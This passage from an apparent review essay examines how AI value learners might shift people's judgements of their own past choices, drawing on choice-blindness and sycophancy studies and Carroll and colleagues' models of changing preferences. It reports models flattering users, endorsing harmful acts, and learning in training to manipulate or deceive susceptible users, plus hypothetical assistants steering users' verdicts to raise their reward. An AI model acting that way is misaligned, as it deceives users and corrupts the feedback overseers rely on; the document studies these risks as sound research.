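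Some of the switching may have been ordinary inconsistency, since there was no control group that chose twice without reading an argument in between. But the arguments clearly had some effect. At first, the people who broke the rule were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (risky in A, safe in B). Afterwards, 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the reverse, which has no well-known defence. People seem to have responded to the quality of the arguments as well as to the pressure to change, and more than half kept their original choices.

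### Showing people their own contradictions

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used people's own standards rather than an outside argument. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them. One rule was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. People accepted six standard rules of rational choice about 85% of the time, and deliberately senseless opposites of those rules only about 10% of the time.

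The same people then chose among lotteries that the researchers had picked to get them to break the rules. Endorsing a rule made no detectable difference to how often people broke it. Finally, the researchers showed each person every case in which a choice contradicted a rule they had endorsed. People could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

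This is close to the kind of verdict a value learner needs, because people are judging their own choices by standards they have accepted. In 47% of the 468 contradictions, they changed the choice to fit the rule, which Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret as admitting a mistake. They dropped the rule in only 13%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using one of the six rules, independence. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same way with a third.

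| Contradictions with | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six standard rules, in the laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their six opposites, in the laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| The opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people were much readier to correct themselves by a sensible rule than by a senseless one, which is good evidence that their verdicts reflected something they cared about. Online, people who endorsed the senseless rule were just as likely to bring their choices into line with it as people who endorsed a sensible one, though far fewer endorsed the senseless rule to begin with (25%, against 75% for independence). Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the weaker online results to less attention and understanding.

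The bottom two rows show a problem for a value learner. If it collected verdicts this way, it would record 31% of the contradictions as admitted mistakes in both cases, although one of the rules makes no sense. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were also about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while people who scored above average did each about equally often. Some of the "corrections" may therefore be deference to whatever rule is on the screen.

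Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the procedure favoured the standard rules. Senseless rules make the others look good by comparison, and an abstract rule gives no hint of why anybody might want to break it. Take one of the choices they offered, where each column is an event with the probability shown:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
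|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but option 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and option 2 only 38%, so option 1 is the better choice under a standard rule. However, if the outcome is the one in the last column, someone who chose option 1 gets nothing and knows that option 2 would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret might break the rule on purpose.

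Herweg and colleagues kept the three stages of the original experiment but left out the senseless rules. They called the remaining rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", and let people review all their choices under a rule together, whether or not any of them broke it. The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules. People kept their choices and rejected the rule in about 70% of the violations that had a clear interpretation, and corrected their choices in about 30%.

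The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it, whereas Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never liked the rule. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because neither experiment randomly assigned people to the two procedures. Still, when people in the American laboratory resolved a contradiction, they usually gave up the choice, while the Germans mostly defended it. A value learner would conclude that people often make mistakes if it copied the American questionnaire, but that they usually mean what they do if it copied the German one. It could get either result without lying to anyone or arguing for an answer.

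### Defending choices that people never made

Gambles are unfamiliar, and people may have no firm view about them to begin with. It would be more surprising if they lost track of a choice they had made seconds earlier.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

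People objected at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting every sign of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, raised this to at most 26%. People detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they objected to no more than 27% of the swaps.

Most people then justified the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters rated these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so the first preference hadn't disappeared entirely. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness". In a later experiment with jam and tea, people noticed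 no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Defending a choice can also change what people think later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly altered some of the answers. A week later, people's opinions had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among those who had given arguments for them. The researchers conclude that political opinions can be stable in everyday life and still become flexible when people argue for them. An assistant that asked Dana to explain why the television evenings were fine might therefore change Dana's opinion more than one that gave Dana the explanation.

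The strongest challenge to choice blindness, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), came twenty years after the original experiment. It tested whether people fail to notice that their choices have been swapped or just don't mention it. In its main experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, people picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet, and they rarely picked a pair that hadn't been swapped.

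Ten people never objected to a swap, yet they later identified an average of between six and seven of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them. People's pupils also widened after swaps they didn't report, which suggests surprise at the time.

People could have passed the later test by remembering which picture they had liked, without having noticed a swap at the time. The pupil measurements make this less likely, though the sample was small. The swaps were also easier to detect than in a card trick, because there were more of them and people looked at each picture for five seconds before they had to explain anything.

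In contrast, *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports an experiment in which people online still accepted some choices that weren't theirs, even after the researchers had told them to look out for false feedback. The paper suggests that people weigh their sense that something is wrong against their trust in whoever reports the choice back to them. If that is right, people would be easier to mislead when they trust the system that keeps the record of their choices.

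These experiments separate two things that a value learner could easily confuse. A person may come to believe that a choice was theirs and was a good one, or they may know that something is wrong and go along with it because they are polite, puzzled or eager to finish. The learner receives the same words in both cases. A system that treats verdicts as rulings gains equally from either, so it doesn't need to change anyone's mind if it can make disagreement awkward. But someone who was only going along with it might tell a different person what they really think the next day, whereas someone who had changed their mind would repeat the same verdict.

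### When an AI system takes the user's side

The closest evidence on AI comes from research on quarrels, because "I was in the right" is a verdict on one's own past conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much.

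The researchers first gave 11 models 11,587 queries. On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Of the queries, 2,000 were posts about quarrels from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. When queries described harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed them 47% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer ones have since overtaken, so these rates may not describe the systems people use now.

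Three experiments with 2,405 people in total then tested how such answers affect the people who receive them. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the other, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a model set up to be either flattering or critical.

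| Experiment | People | Conviction of being in the right, flattering compared with critical | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or as AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live chat is the most relevant to Dana because people were judging something they had really done. After a single conversation, the difference in conviction was about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants' messages to the other person in the quarrel also differed, with 75% of those who had received criticism apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

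Using a neutral tone instead of a warm one did not reduce the replies' effect on people's verdicts. Nor did believing that a reply came from an AI rather than a human, although people who believed this trusted the reply less and rated it lower.

People also preferred the flattering replies. They rated the replies' quality about 9% to 15% higher, trusted the source more, and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This is a problem for checking a verdict by asking people whether they reached it soundly, because someone who believes they have just consulted an objective adviser has good reason to say yes.

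The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's conviction and how much from criticism lowering it. The kind of conflict used also made an effect easier to find. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for conflicts that were ambiguous, so that people's beliefs would have room to change, and fairly low-stakes, to avoid causing distress. A verdict someone has held for ten years would presumably change less.

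### Higher ratings and changed verdicts

Dana's assistant gained by soothing because the resulting verdict led to higher scores. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that the replies that made people more forgiving of themselves also got higher ratings. In the live chat, flattery raised rated quality by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding it for pushing people to judge themselves more leniently, without having decided to.

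None of this shows a system planning to change a verdict. The researchers decided which model would flatter and which would criticise, and the ratings had no effect on how either model behaved.

It doesn't even show that the changed verdicts caused the higher ratings. People may have liked the flattering replies because they enjoy being agreed with, and a reply that pleased them just as much without changing their opinion of the quarrel might have earned the same ratings. In that case the changed verdict would be a by-product of pleasing people, whereas for Dana's assistant it was the means of getting a higher score. Developers could get rid of a by-product by finding another way for the model to please people, but if they blocked one way of changing the verdict, a system that gains from the change would look for another.

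An earlier experiment tested whether training can produce manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn good feedback from users simulated by other language models, in settings that included therapy-like chats and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Using another model to filter out bad behaviour during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

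The researchers had built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can find a weakness, but not how many people have one. Cheng and colleagues studied real people, most of whom seem to have been susceptible to some degree, but they didn't train a system on the results. No single experiment here covers the whole process, in which a system is rewarded according to real people's verdicts, learns to change those verdicts, and gets more reward as a result.

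The closest case outside a laboratory is from 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. This is consistent with a model learning to please users, but it doesn't show whether the model changed what users thought of their own choices, or whether it would have been rewarded for doing so.

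### A campaign or a conversation?

Research on persuasion gives a rough idea of how much an AI system might influence people if it tried. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. So a lack of skill is unlikely to hold back a system that gains from changing people's verdicts on their own mistakes.

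But AI systems that are good at open argument may not be good at slow, hidden influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hidden influence on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

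Dana's assistant would benefit from soothing her if the effect were the larger of these figures, but not the smaller. It gained 8 points if her verdict changed and lost 1 point by soothing her. Raising the probability of the easier verdict by 0.01 would gain it only 0.08 points on average, so a covert campaign like this one would not be worthwhile. Raising it by 0.21 would gain 1.68 points, which is still more than the point it lost. The original example assumed an increase of 0.6, well above both figures.

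A long campaign already looked harder to learn than a well-timed remark, given Carroll and colleagues' point about training horizons, and this comparison suggests that it may also achieve less. An auditor would find a single conversation more easily than weeks of scattered hints. But the conversation might not look like manipulation, because an assistant that openly tells Dana that everyone needs rest hides only its reason for saying so.

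Opinions about economic policy are an imperfect guide to verdicts on one's own mistakes. Those verdicts could be easier to change, since most people want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and participants in the quarrel experiments preferred replies that told them so. They could also be harder to change, because Dana knows far more about how those evenings felt than most people know about economic policy. A system that gained from making Dana feel guilty would be working against the wish for reassurance, and the quarrel experiments can't separate the effects of criticism and flattery.

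### The experiment nobody has reported

The most useful experiment would follow verdicts over time. People would write down their verdicts on some of their recent choices before talking to any system. Researchers would then randomly assign them to an assistant trained to earn a particular verdict, an ordinary assistant, or no assistant, and ask for their verdicts again the next day and a month later. Cheng and colleagues measured conviction straight after one conversation, so their results can't show whether it lasted.

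Before the last round of questions, half the participants should also learn what the assistant had been trained to do. If they returned to their original verdicts, a value learner could undo some of the damage by telling people about the influence and asking again. If they defended the new verdicts, as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they had rejected, disclosure would not be enough. The experiment could also ask about choices the assistant had never mentioned. The answers would show whether the assistant had changed one verdict or the person's general standard for what counts as a mistake, which none of the AI experiments here measured.

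One obstacle is ethical, because researchers would have to train a system to manipulate participants over choices that matter enough for the result to be meaningful. Simulated users avoid that problem, but how easily their verdicts change depends on the model used to simulate them.

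## When a person's verdict changes, which version should count?

In March, Dana called the television evenings a mistake. By the end of April, after a month of talking to the assistant, Dana says they were well spent. Both verdicts are sincere, and the assistant has to decide which to use when planning for May. It could follow the later one because Dana has had longer to think, or the earlier one because the assistant had not yet influenced it.

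The main formal treatment of this problem is the 2024 paper in which Carroll and colleagues introduced Bob and his conspiracy videos. They compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person a system should serve, and they find a serious fault in each.

### A model of people who change

Most models in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, use one reward function for every step. Carroll and colleagues use a family of them, one for each condition the person might be in. Their model has five parts:

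- s is the state of the outside world.
- θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything about them that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new world state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives a step when their cognitive state is θ.

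Because the action affects θ′, the system can change how the person evaluates things. A person in one cognitive state can also score steps that took place in another, as Dana does in April when looking back on March.

Verdicts about one's own mistakes fit this model well. If Dana calls an evening a mistake, then some other available evening would have scored higher under Dana's present reward function. The evening is over and can't change, so if Dana's sincere verdict on it changes, θ must have changed.

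Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from that person in their present cognitive state. Such techniques pick up biases and passing urges along with lasting preferences, so θ includes all three. For example, a technique that assumes people choose well may infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose.

Sometimes a person's verdict seems to change because they have learned a fact, not because they want something different. Suppose Dana learns from a doctor in April that they were ill all through March, and stops calling the evenings a mistake. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to call this a new reward function, but they argue that nobody can separate beliefs from wants without making value judgements. For example, a designer who scored everything by what Dana would say with correct beliefs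 would have to decide which beliefs about rest, talent and ambition are correct.

Carroll and colleagues doubt the simpler view that Dana has one true reward function, and they see no practical way to find that function if it exists. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an obstacle to inferring it from Dana's inconsistent feedback. Another approach would be to put Dana in a condition to judge perfectly, but Dana would then have to know everything, like the ideal observer described by the philosopher Roderick Firth.

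### Bob's two reward functions

Each day, a recommender either does nothing or shows Bob a conspiracy video. A video makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The score he gives each action depends on his cognitive state.

| | Recommender does nothing | Recommender shows a video |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

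Natural Bob wants no conspiracy videos, even on days when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants them every day, even on days when he has returned to his natural state. Over five days that begin with Bob in his natural state, the two simplest plans score as follows.

| Plan | Total by natural Bob's standard | Total by converted Bob's standard | Total if each day's Bob scores that day |
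|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing every day | 50 | −500 | 50 |
| Show a video every day | −500 | 500 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. More evidence about Bob would not resolve the ambiguity, because the recommender in this model already has both of his reward functions and an exact description of how its videos affect him. Somebody still has to decide which reward function should count.

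### Eight ways to decide

The score that the person would give step t in cognitive state θ is r(t, θ). Their actual cognitive state at step t is θ(t). There are H steps, so they start in state θ(0) and end in state θ(H).

| Objective | What the system tries to maximise | What it does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(t, θ(t)) | Converts him if there are at least three days |
| Final | Σ r(t, θ(H)) | Converts him even if there is only one day |
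| Initial | Σ r(t, θ(0)) | Leaves natural Bob alone, keeps converted Bob converted |
| Natural shifts | Σ r(t, θ), averaged over the states he would have been in at step t if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(t, θ(t)), using only policies under which θ develops as it would have if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | r(t, θ(t)) for the present step only | Leaves natural Bob alone, keeps converted Bob converted |
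| Privileged | Σ r(t, θ\*), for one chosen state θ\* | Depends on which Bob the designer chose |
| ParetoUD | No sum: every reachable version of the person must like the policy at least as much as inaction | Leaves him alone |

The real-time objective is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time roughly follow this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. But in Bob's case, many days that converted Bob enjoys outweigh one bad day for natural Bob. A defender of this objective might reply that natural Bob should have scored the first video at −1,000 if he minded it that much. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and neither would have a reason to stop escalating.

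The real-time objective is harder to defend in a second example. Suppose a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their ordinary state, but 25 and 20 once influenced. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over five steps, doing nothing earns 5 × 5 = 25, while influencing the person on every step but the last earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The objective therefore selects a plan that neither version wants, because it treats 25 points from one version as worth more than 5 from the other. Dana's two wants raised the same problem of scale.

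The final objective relies on hindsight. People often understand their choices better afterwards, and developers use a similar approach when they ask users to rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. Dana's assistant used this objective when it scored the whole month by a verdict given at the end. Of the eight objectives, this one gives a system the most freedom because it ignores the person's earlier objections. If Bob watches a single video, the resulting Bob gives that choice 100, while natural Bob would have given doing nothing 10.

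Scoring everything by the initial state removes the direct gain from changing a verdict, since later verdicts don't count. But it also ignores anything people learn later. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns what he wants. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after he would have questioned them himself. If the initial state, θ(0), is converted Bob, the recommender will even convert him again whenever he lapses.

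The initial objective can also push a person out of the state whose values it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he becomes a poet he dislikes it, and his new self scores each further step at −10. The assistant should still keep encouraging him for ever, judged by the original Derek's values.

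Under the natural-shifts objective, each of Dana's evenings would be judged by what Dana would have thought at that time without the assistant's influence, so the standard could change from March to April. This leaves room for people to mature and gives the assistant no credit for verdicts it produced. But people left alone don't always come to see things more clearly. Someone whose low spirits deepen over the winter may come to think that nothing they do is worthwhile, and the system would have to judge the later weeks by that standard. The objective doesn't help Derek either. He would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so ambition remains the standard and the assistant still turns him into an unhappy poet.

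The constrained version forbids any influence and then lets the person score each moment as they live it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing. A tutor or therapist could not do their job if they had to leave θ developing exactly as it would have without them.

A myopic system optimizes only for the current step, so it gains nothing by changing how someone will judge later steps. It can still gain by influencing the person within that step, such as with a misleading headline or a compliment just before the user gives a rating. It also can't provide help that requires planning ahead.

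### When the person chooses the judge

Designers who propose to correct for a person's biases have the privileged objective in mind. A method that infers and serves what Dana would choose without temptation has picked the untempted Dana as θ\*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to serve what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, picks those better-informed, faster-thinking people as θ\*. Carroll and colleagues object that the mathematics doesn't identify the right state, and that a good choice may still have bad results, as it does if a designer picks the ambitious Derek. They don't object to the privileged objective if the designer picks the right state.

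A designer who doesn't want to impose a choice could ask the person which version of themselves to trust. But the answer is itself a verdict about which verdicts to trust, and the person gives it in a particular cognitive state.

Natural Bob and converted Bob would each nominate themselves, so the answer depends on when the recommender asks. Asking on the first day privileges the initial objective, which risks locking him in. Asking on the last day privileges the final objective. The recommender can then score 500 by converting Bob before it asks, compared with 50 for leaving him alone, so letting him choose the judge doesn't remove the incentive to convert him.

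People don't always want their current self to be the judge, however. At eleven at night, Dana might say, "Don't listen to me now, ask me at breakfast," and might still agree at breakfast. If Dana chooses the same judge both times, a value learner no longer gains anything just by soothing Dana at night. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar argument by the economist David George, who thought that people's preferences about their own preferences could serve as a standard as long as they don't change along with the preferences being judged.

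This would be an improvement only if the assistant has little influence over the nomination. Suppose Dana at breakfast always calls the evenings a mistake, but Dana at night can be persuaded to say the opposite. As in the original example, the scores differ by 8 points and the assistant loses 1 point by talking to Dana. The assistant then gains if its talk raises the chance that Dana nominates the night-time self by more than 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. Changing Dana's general standard of what counts as a mistake would probably do this.

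Dana might also have a preference that isn't about television, such as "I don't want anybody to talk me out of this." The model can't represent that directly because its reward functions score only actions and their results. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending them so that a person could also score the change from one reward function to another.

### Giving every version a veto

ParetoUD avoids picking a judge. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

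EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the reward function of someone in cognitive state θ, and a state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

This rule never compares one version's points with another's, so rescaling a want doesn't affect it. It also permits influence that every version of the person welcomes. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all prefer either career to staying undecided. The system may therefore persuade Taylor to take up one of them.

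When the versions disagree more sharply, doing nothing may be the only permitted policy. This happened in four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues tabulated the best policies. They accept this result and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

The veto also has the odd effect of allowing a system to do less the more it can influence people. A recommender that can make Bob believe only two things has to satisfy two versions of him, while one that could make him believe almost anything would have to satisfy every version it could produce, including some with very strange tastes. This is a sensible precaution against manipulation, but it would also stop the more influential system from giving ordinary help because versions of Bob who will never exist would object.

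ParetoUD allows the system to choose either career for Taylor, who will endorse whichever one it chooses. If cooks are easier to serve than teachers, the rule doesn't stop the system from choosing on that basis.

### The same numbers, a different story

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An artificial personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

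Diana's scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on those must treat the two alike. Many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone and the trainer to get Diana off the couch, but no such rule can do both. Carroll and colleagues add that leaving Diana alone is also defensible, since she may have a right not to be bothered.

One objection is that the description omits what happened between the two states, and that a fuller description would distinguish a change caused by exercise from one caused by propaganda. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information and turn it into scores.

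They also prove that once somebody has decided how to score whole histories, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single unchanging reward function, provided this function can depend on everything that has happened so far. Such information could go into that function, so a designer could give different weight to a verdict Dana reached after reading old diaries than to one reached after a week of soothing. The designer would still need a criterion for which changes are legitimate, which the result does not provide.

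### Better off, as judged by themselves

Two cases help test the candidates. Sam answers work email until midnight most nights. In the first case, Sam sees nothing wrong with this and goes to a therapist about sleeping badly. After eight sessions, Sam thinks the late email is a mistake. In the second case, Sam already thinks it is a mistake and asks an assistant for help stopping. The assistant scores well whenever Sam sends an email it drafted. For several weeks it tells Sam that everyone in this line of work does the same, and after that Sam thinks the late email is fine.

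Both changes happen through conversation, and Sam is sincere after each. Most people would trust the change the therapist brought about more than the other. A good criterion should explain why without assuming that late email is a mistake, because a therapist might just as well help someone stop feeling guilty about a harmless habit.

Welfare economists have debated a similar question. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended changing how choices are presented, for example by changing the default option, while leaving all the options open. Their aim was to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

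The economist Robert Sugden objected in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* (2017) that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of that phrase. The first applies very widely but no longer rules out paternalism. The second requires that people really do want to make the choices the nudge encourages, which is true in far fewer cases than the book's argument needs.

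Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, replied by separating three kinds of case. In the first, people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as when Sam wants a quiet evening but can't find the setting that silences the inbox. In the second, people struggle with self-control, as when Sam has resolved to stop but keeps giving in. In the third, people would be content with the results of any of several nudges, or the nudge itself forms the preference by which they later judge it.

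Sam's therapist case and Taylor's choice of career both belong in that last group. The assistant case began as a problem of self-control, which Sam had asked for help with, but the assistant turned it into a case where the help formed the judgement. A system that people judge by their later satisfaction has an incentive to do this whenever self-control is hard to improve.

If the only test is whether Sam feels better off afterwards, both cases pass. Sunstein recognised this difficulty and suggested that, in these cases, we look directly at people's welfare or find out what people typically choose when they are well informed and choosing actively.

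Either suggestion would give a value learner some evidence besides the disputed verdict. It could look at how Sam sleeps, or at what other people decided after trying a month with late email and a month without. But sleep is only part of a good life, and if the system asks Sam how life is going overall, the answer may be as easy to influence as the verdict was. Other people's choices show what suits most of them, and Sam may be different. Those people would also have to be free of the same influence, which would be hard to arrange if they all used the same assistant.

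Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, a reply to Sunstein's comment, thought the problem with these cases was more serious than difficulty. He and Sunstein discussed Thomas, who has to decide whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. If his later judgement is the standard, any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off. Sugden also thought it wrong to describe the nudge as changing what Thomas prefers. In his view, Thomas's judgement depends on the context, including which considerations somebody has drawn to his attention, so we cannot use that judgement to decide which context to put him in.

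This argument is equally strong against a single later verdict and a single earlier one. Sam's first verdict in the therapist case also had a context, an office where everybody answered email at midnight. But the argument doesn't show that judgements from several contexts are useless together. If Sam gives the same verdict on holiday, after a bad night and after a good one, that verdict depends less on context than Thomas's does.

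The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar test, which Carroll and colleagues treat as a special case of their veto rule. A nudge passes if the person approves of it both before and after being nudged. Pettigrew lets people take their other selves into account when they answer, so they don't have to judge only by what they value at that moment.

This allowance changes the result for the therapist. If asked beforehand, "Do you want to be talked out of answering email?", Sam would have said no, but Sam might well have said yes to "Do you want to find out why you sleep badly, even if you have to give something up?" The therapist passes under the second question. The assistant fails under either, because Sam had asked it for the opposite of what it did.

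The test therefore separates the two cases, but its result depends on how someone words the question. It would also reject some good therapy, such as sessions that a reluctant client attended only to please a partner but was later glad to have had.

### The way the change came about

AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann focuses on how a person's views change rather than on the views they held before or after. Her series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, argues that people's values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence such changes. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more freely they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

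Ammann illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks, free to give up at any time. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference between them must lie in how they acquired it. A third person acquires the taste from a recommender's videos without looking for it, and Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

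The therapist does well by this standard because Sam chose to go, can argue with the therapist, and can leave. The assistant does worse because Sam tried to direct the change and the assistant steered it the opposite way. Sam could also have closed the assistant at any time, but the assistant removed Sam's wish to do so. A workable version of the standard would have to count that as a loss of control, without also counting every time a good argument makes someone stop resisting.

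The ability to turn back is not always necessary either. A person with an addiction may ask a clinic not to let them leave for a month. They give up control during the treatment, but they chose to do so beforehand, which seems to matter more.

Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. A cautious designer could violate the second requirement by having the assistant treat Sam's first verdict as permanent. In the therapist case, the assistant would then have helped Sam answer email faster, and perhaps filtered out anything that might have raised a doubt. It would have interfered with how Sam's values developed without ever changing Sam's mind.

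### Marks of manipulation

Another approach is to look for bad influence directly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four marks that earlier definitions of manipulation use in different combinations. The table applies them to Sam's two cases.

| Mark | What it means | The therapist | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The influence raises the influencer's reward | Perhaps, if Sam pays by the session | Yes, because Sam sends more email |
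| Intent | The influence looks like part of a plan to achieve something | Yes | Unclear |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the other party is trying to change them | Partly, if Sam can't see where the questions lead | Yes, since Sam doesn't know how it earns its score |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without it | Depends on whether the email was a mistake | Depends on whether the email was a mistake |

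None of the four marks settles the matter alone. An AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training, but it may never act on the incentive, for example because training didn't go on long enough. Systems can also learn manipulation without being rewarded for it, by imitating manipulative people in their training data. Still, Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. The incentive is also the mark that developers can most easily change, so it is a useful warning sign even if it doesn't belong in the definition of manipulation.

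Intent counts more heavily against the therapist, who plans the sessions carefully, than against the assistant, which may only have learned that emails tend to get sent after it offers reassurance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they don't mean to imply that it has a mind. One possible test is to change the effect of the behaviour and see whether the system adapts. For example, a developer could simulate a version of Sam who doesn't respond to reassurance. If the assistant switched to flattery, and then to warnings about Sam's career, its reassurance would seem less likely to be just a habit.

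Covertness seems to separate the cases best. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. Recent work often treats covertness as central. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them, and tests whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effect on people's beliefs. It builds on an experiment in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs while giving everyday advice.

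Sam's cases do differ in whether the aims are hidden. The therapist could explain the purpose of every question without spoiling the treatment, but the assistant would find it harder to keep reassuring Sam after explaining that it scores points for each email sent.

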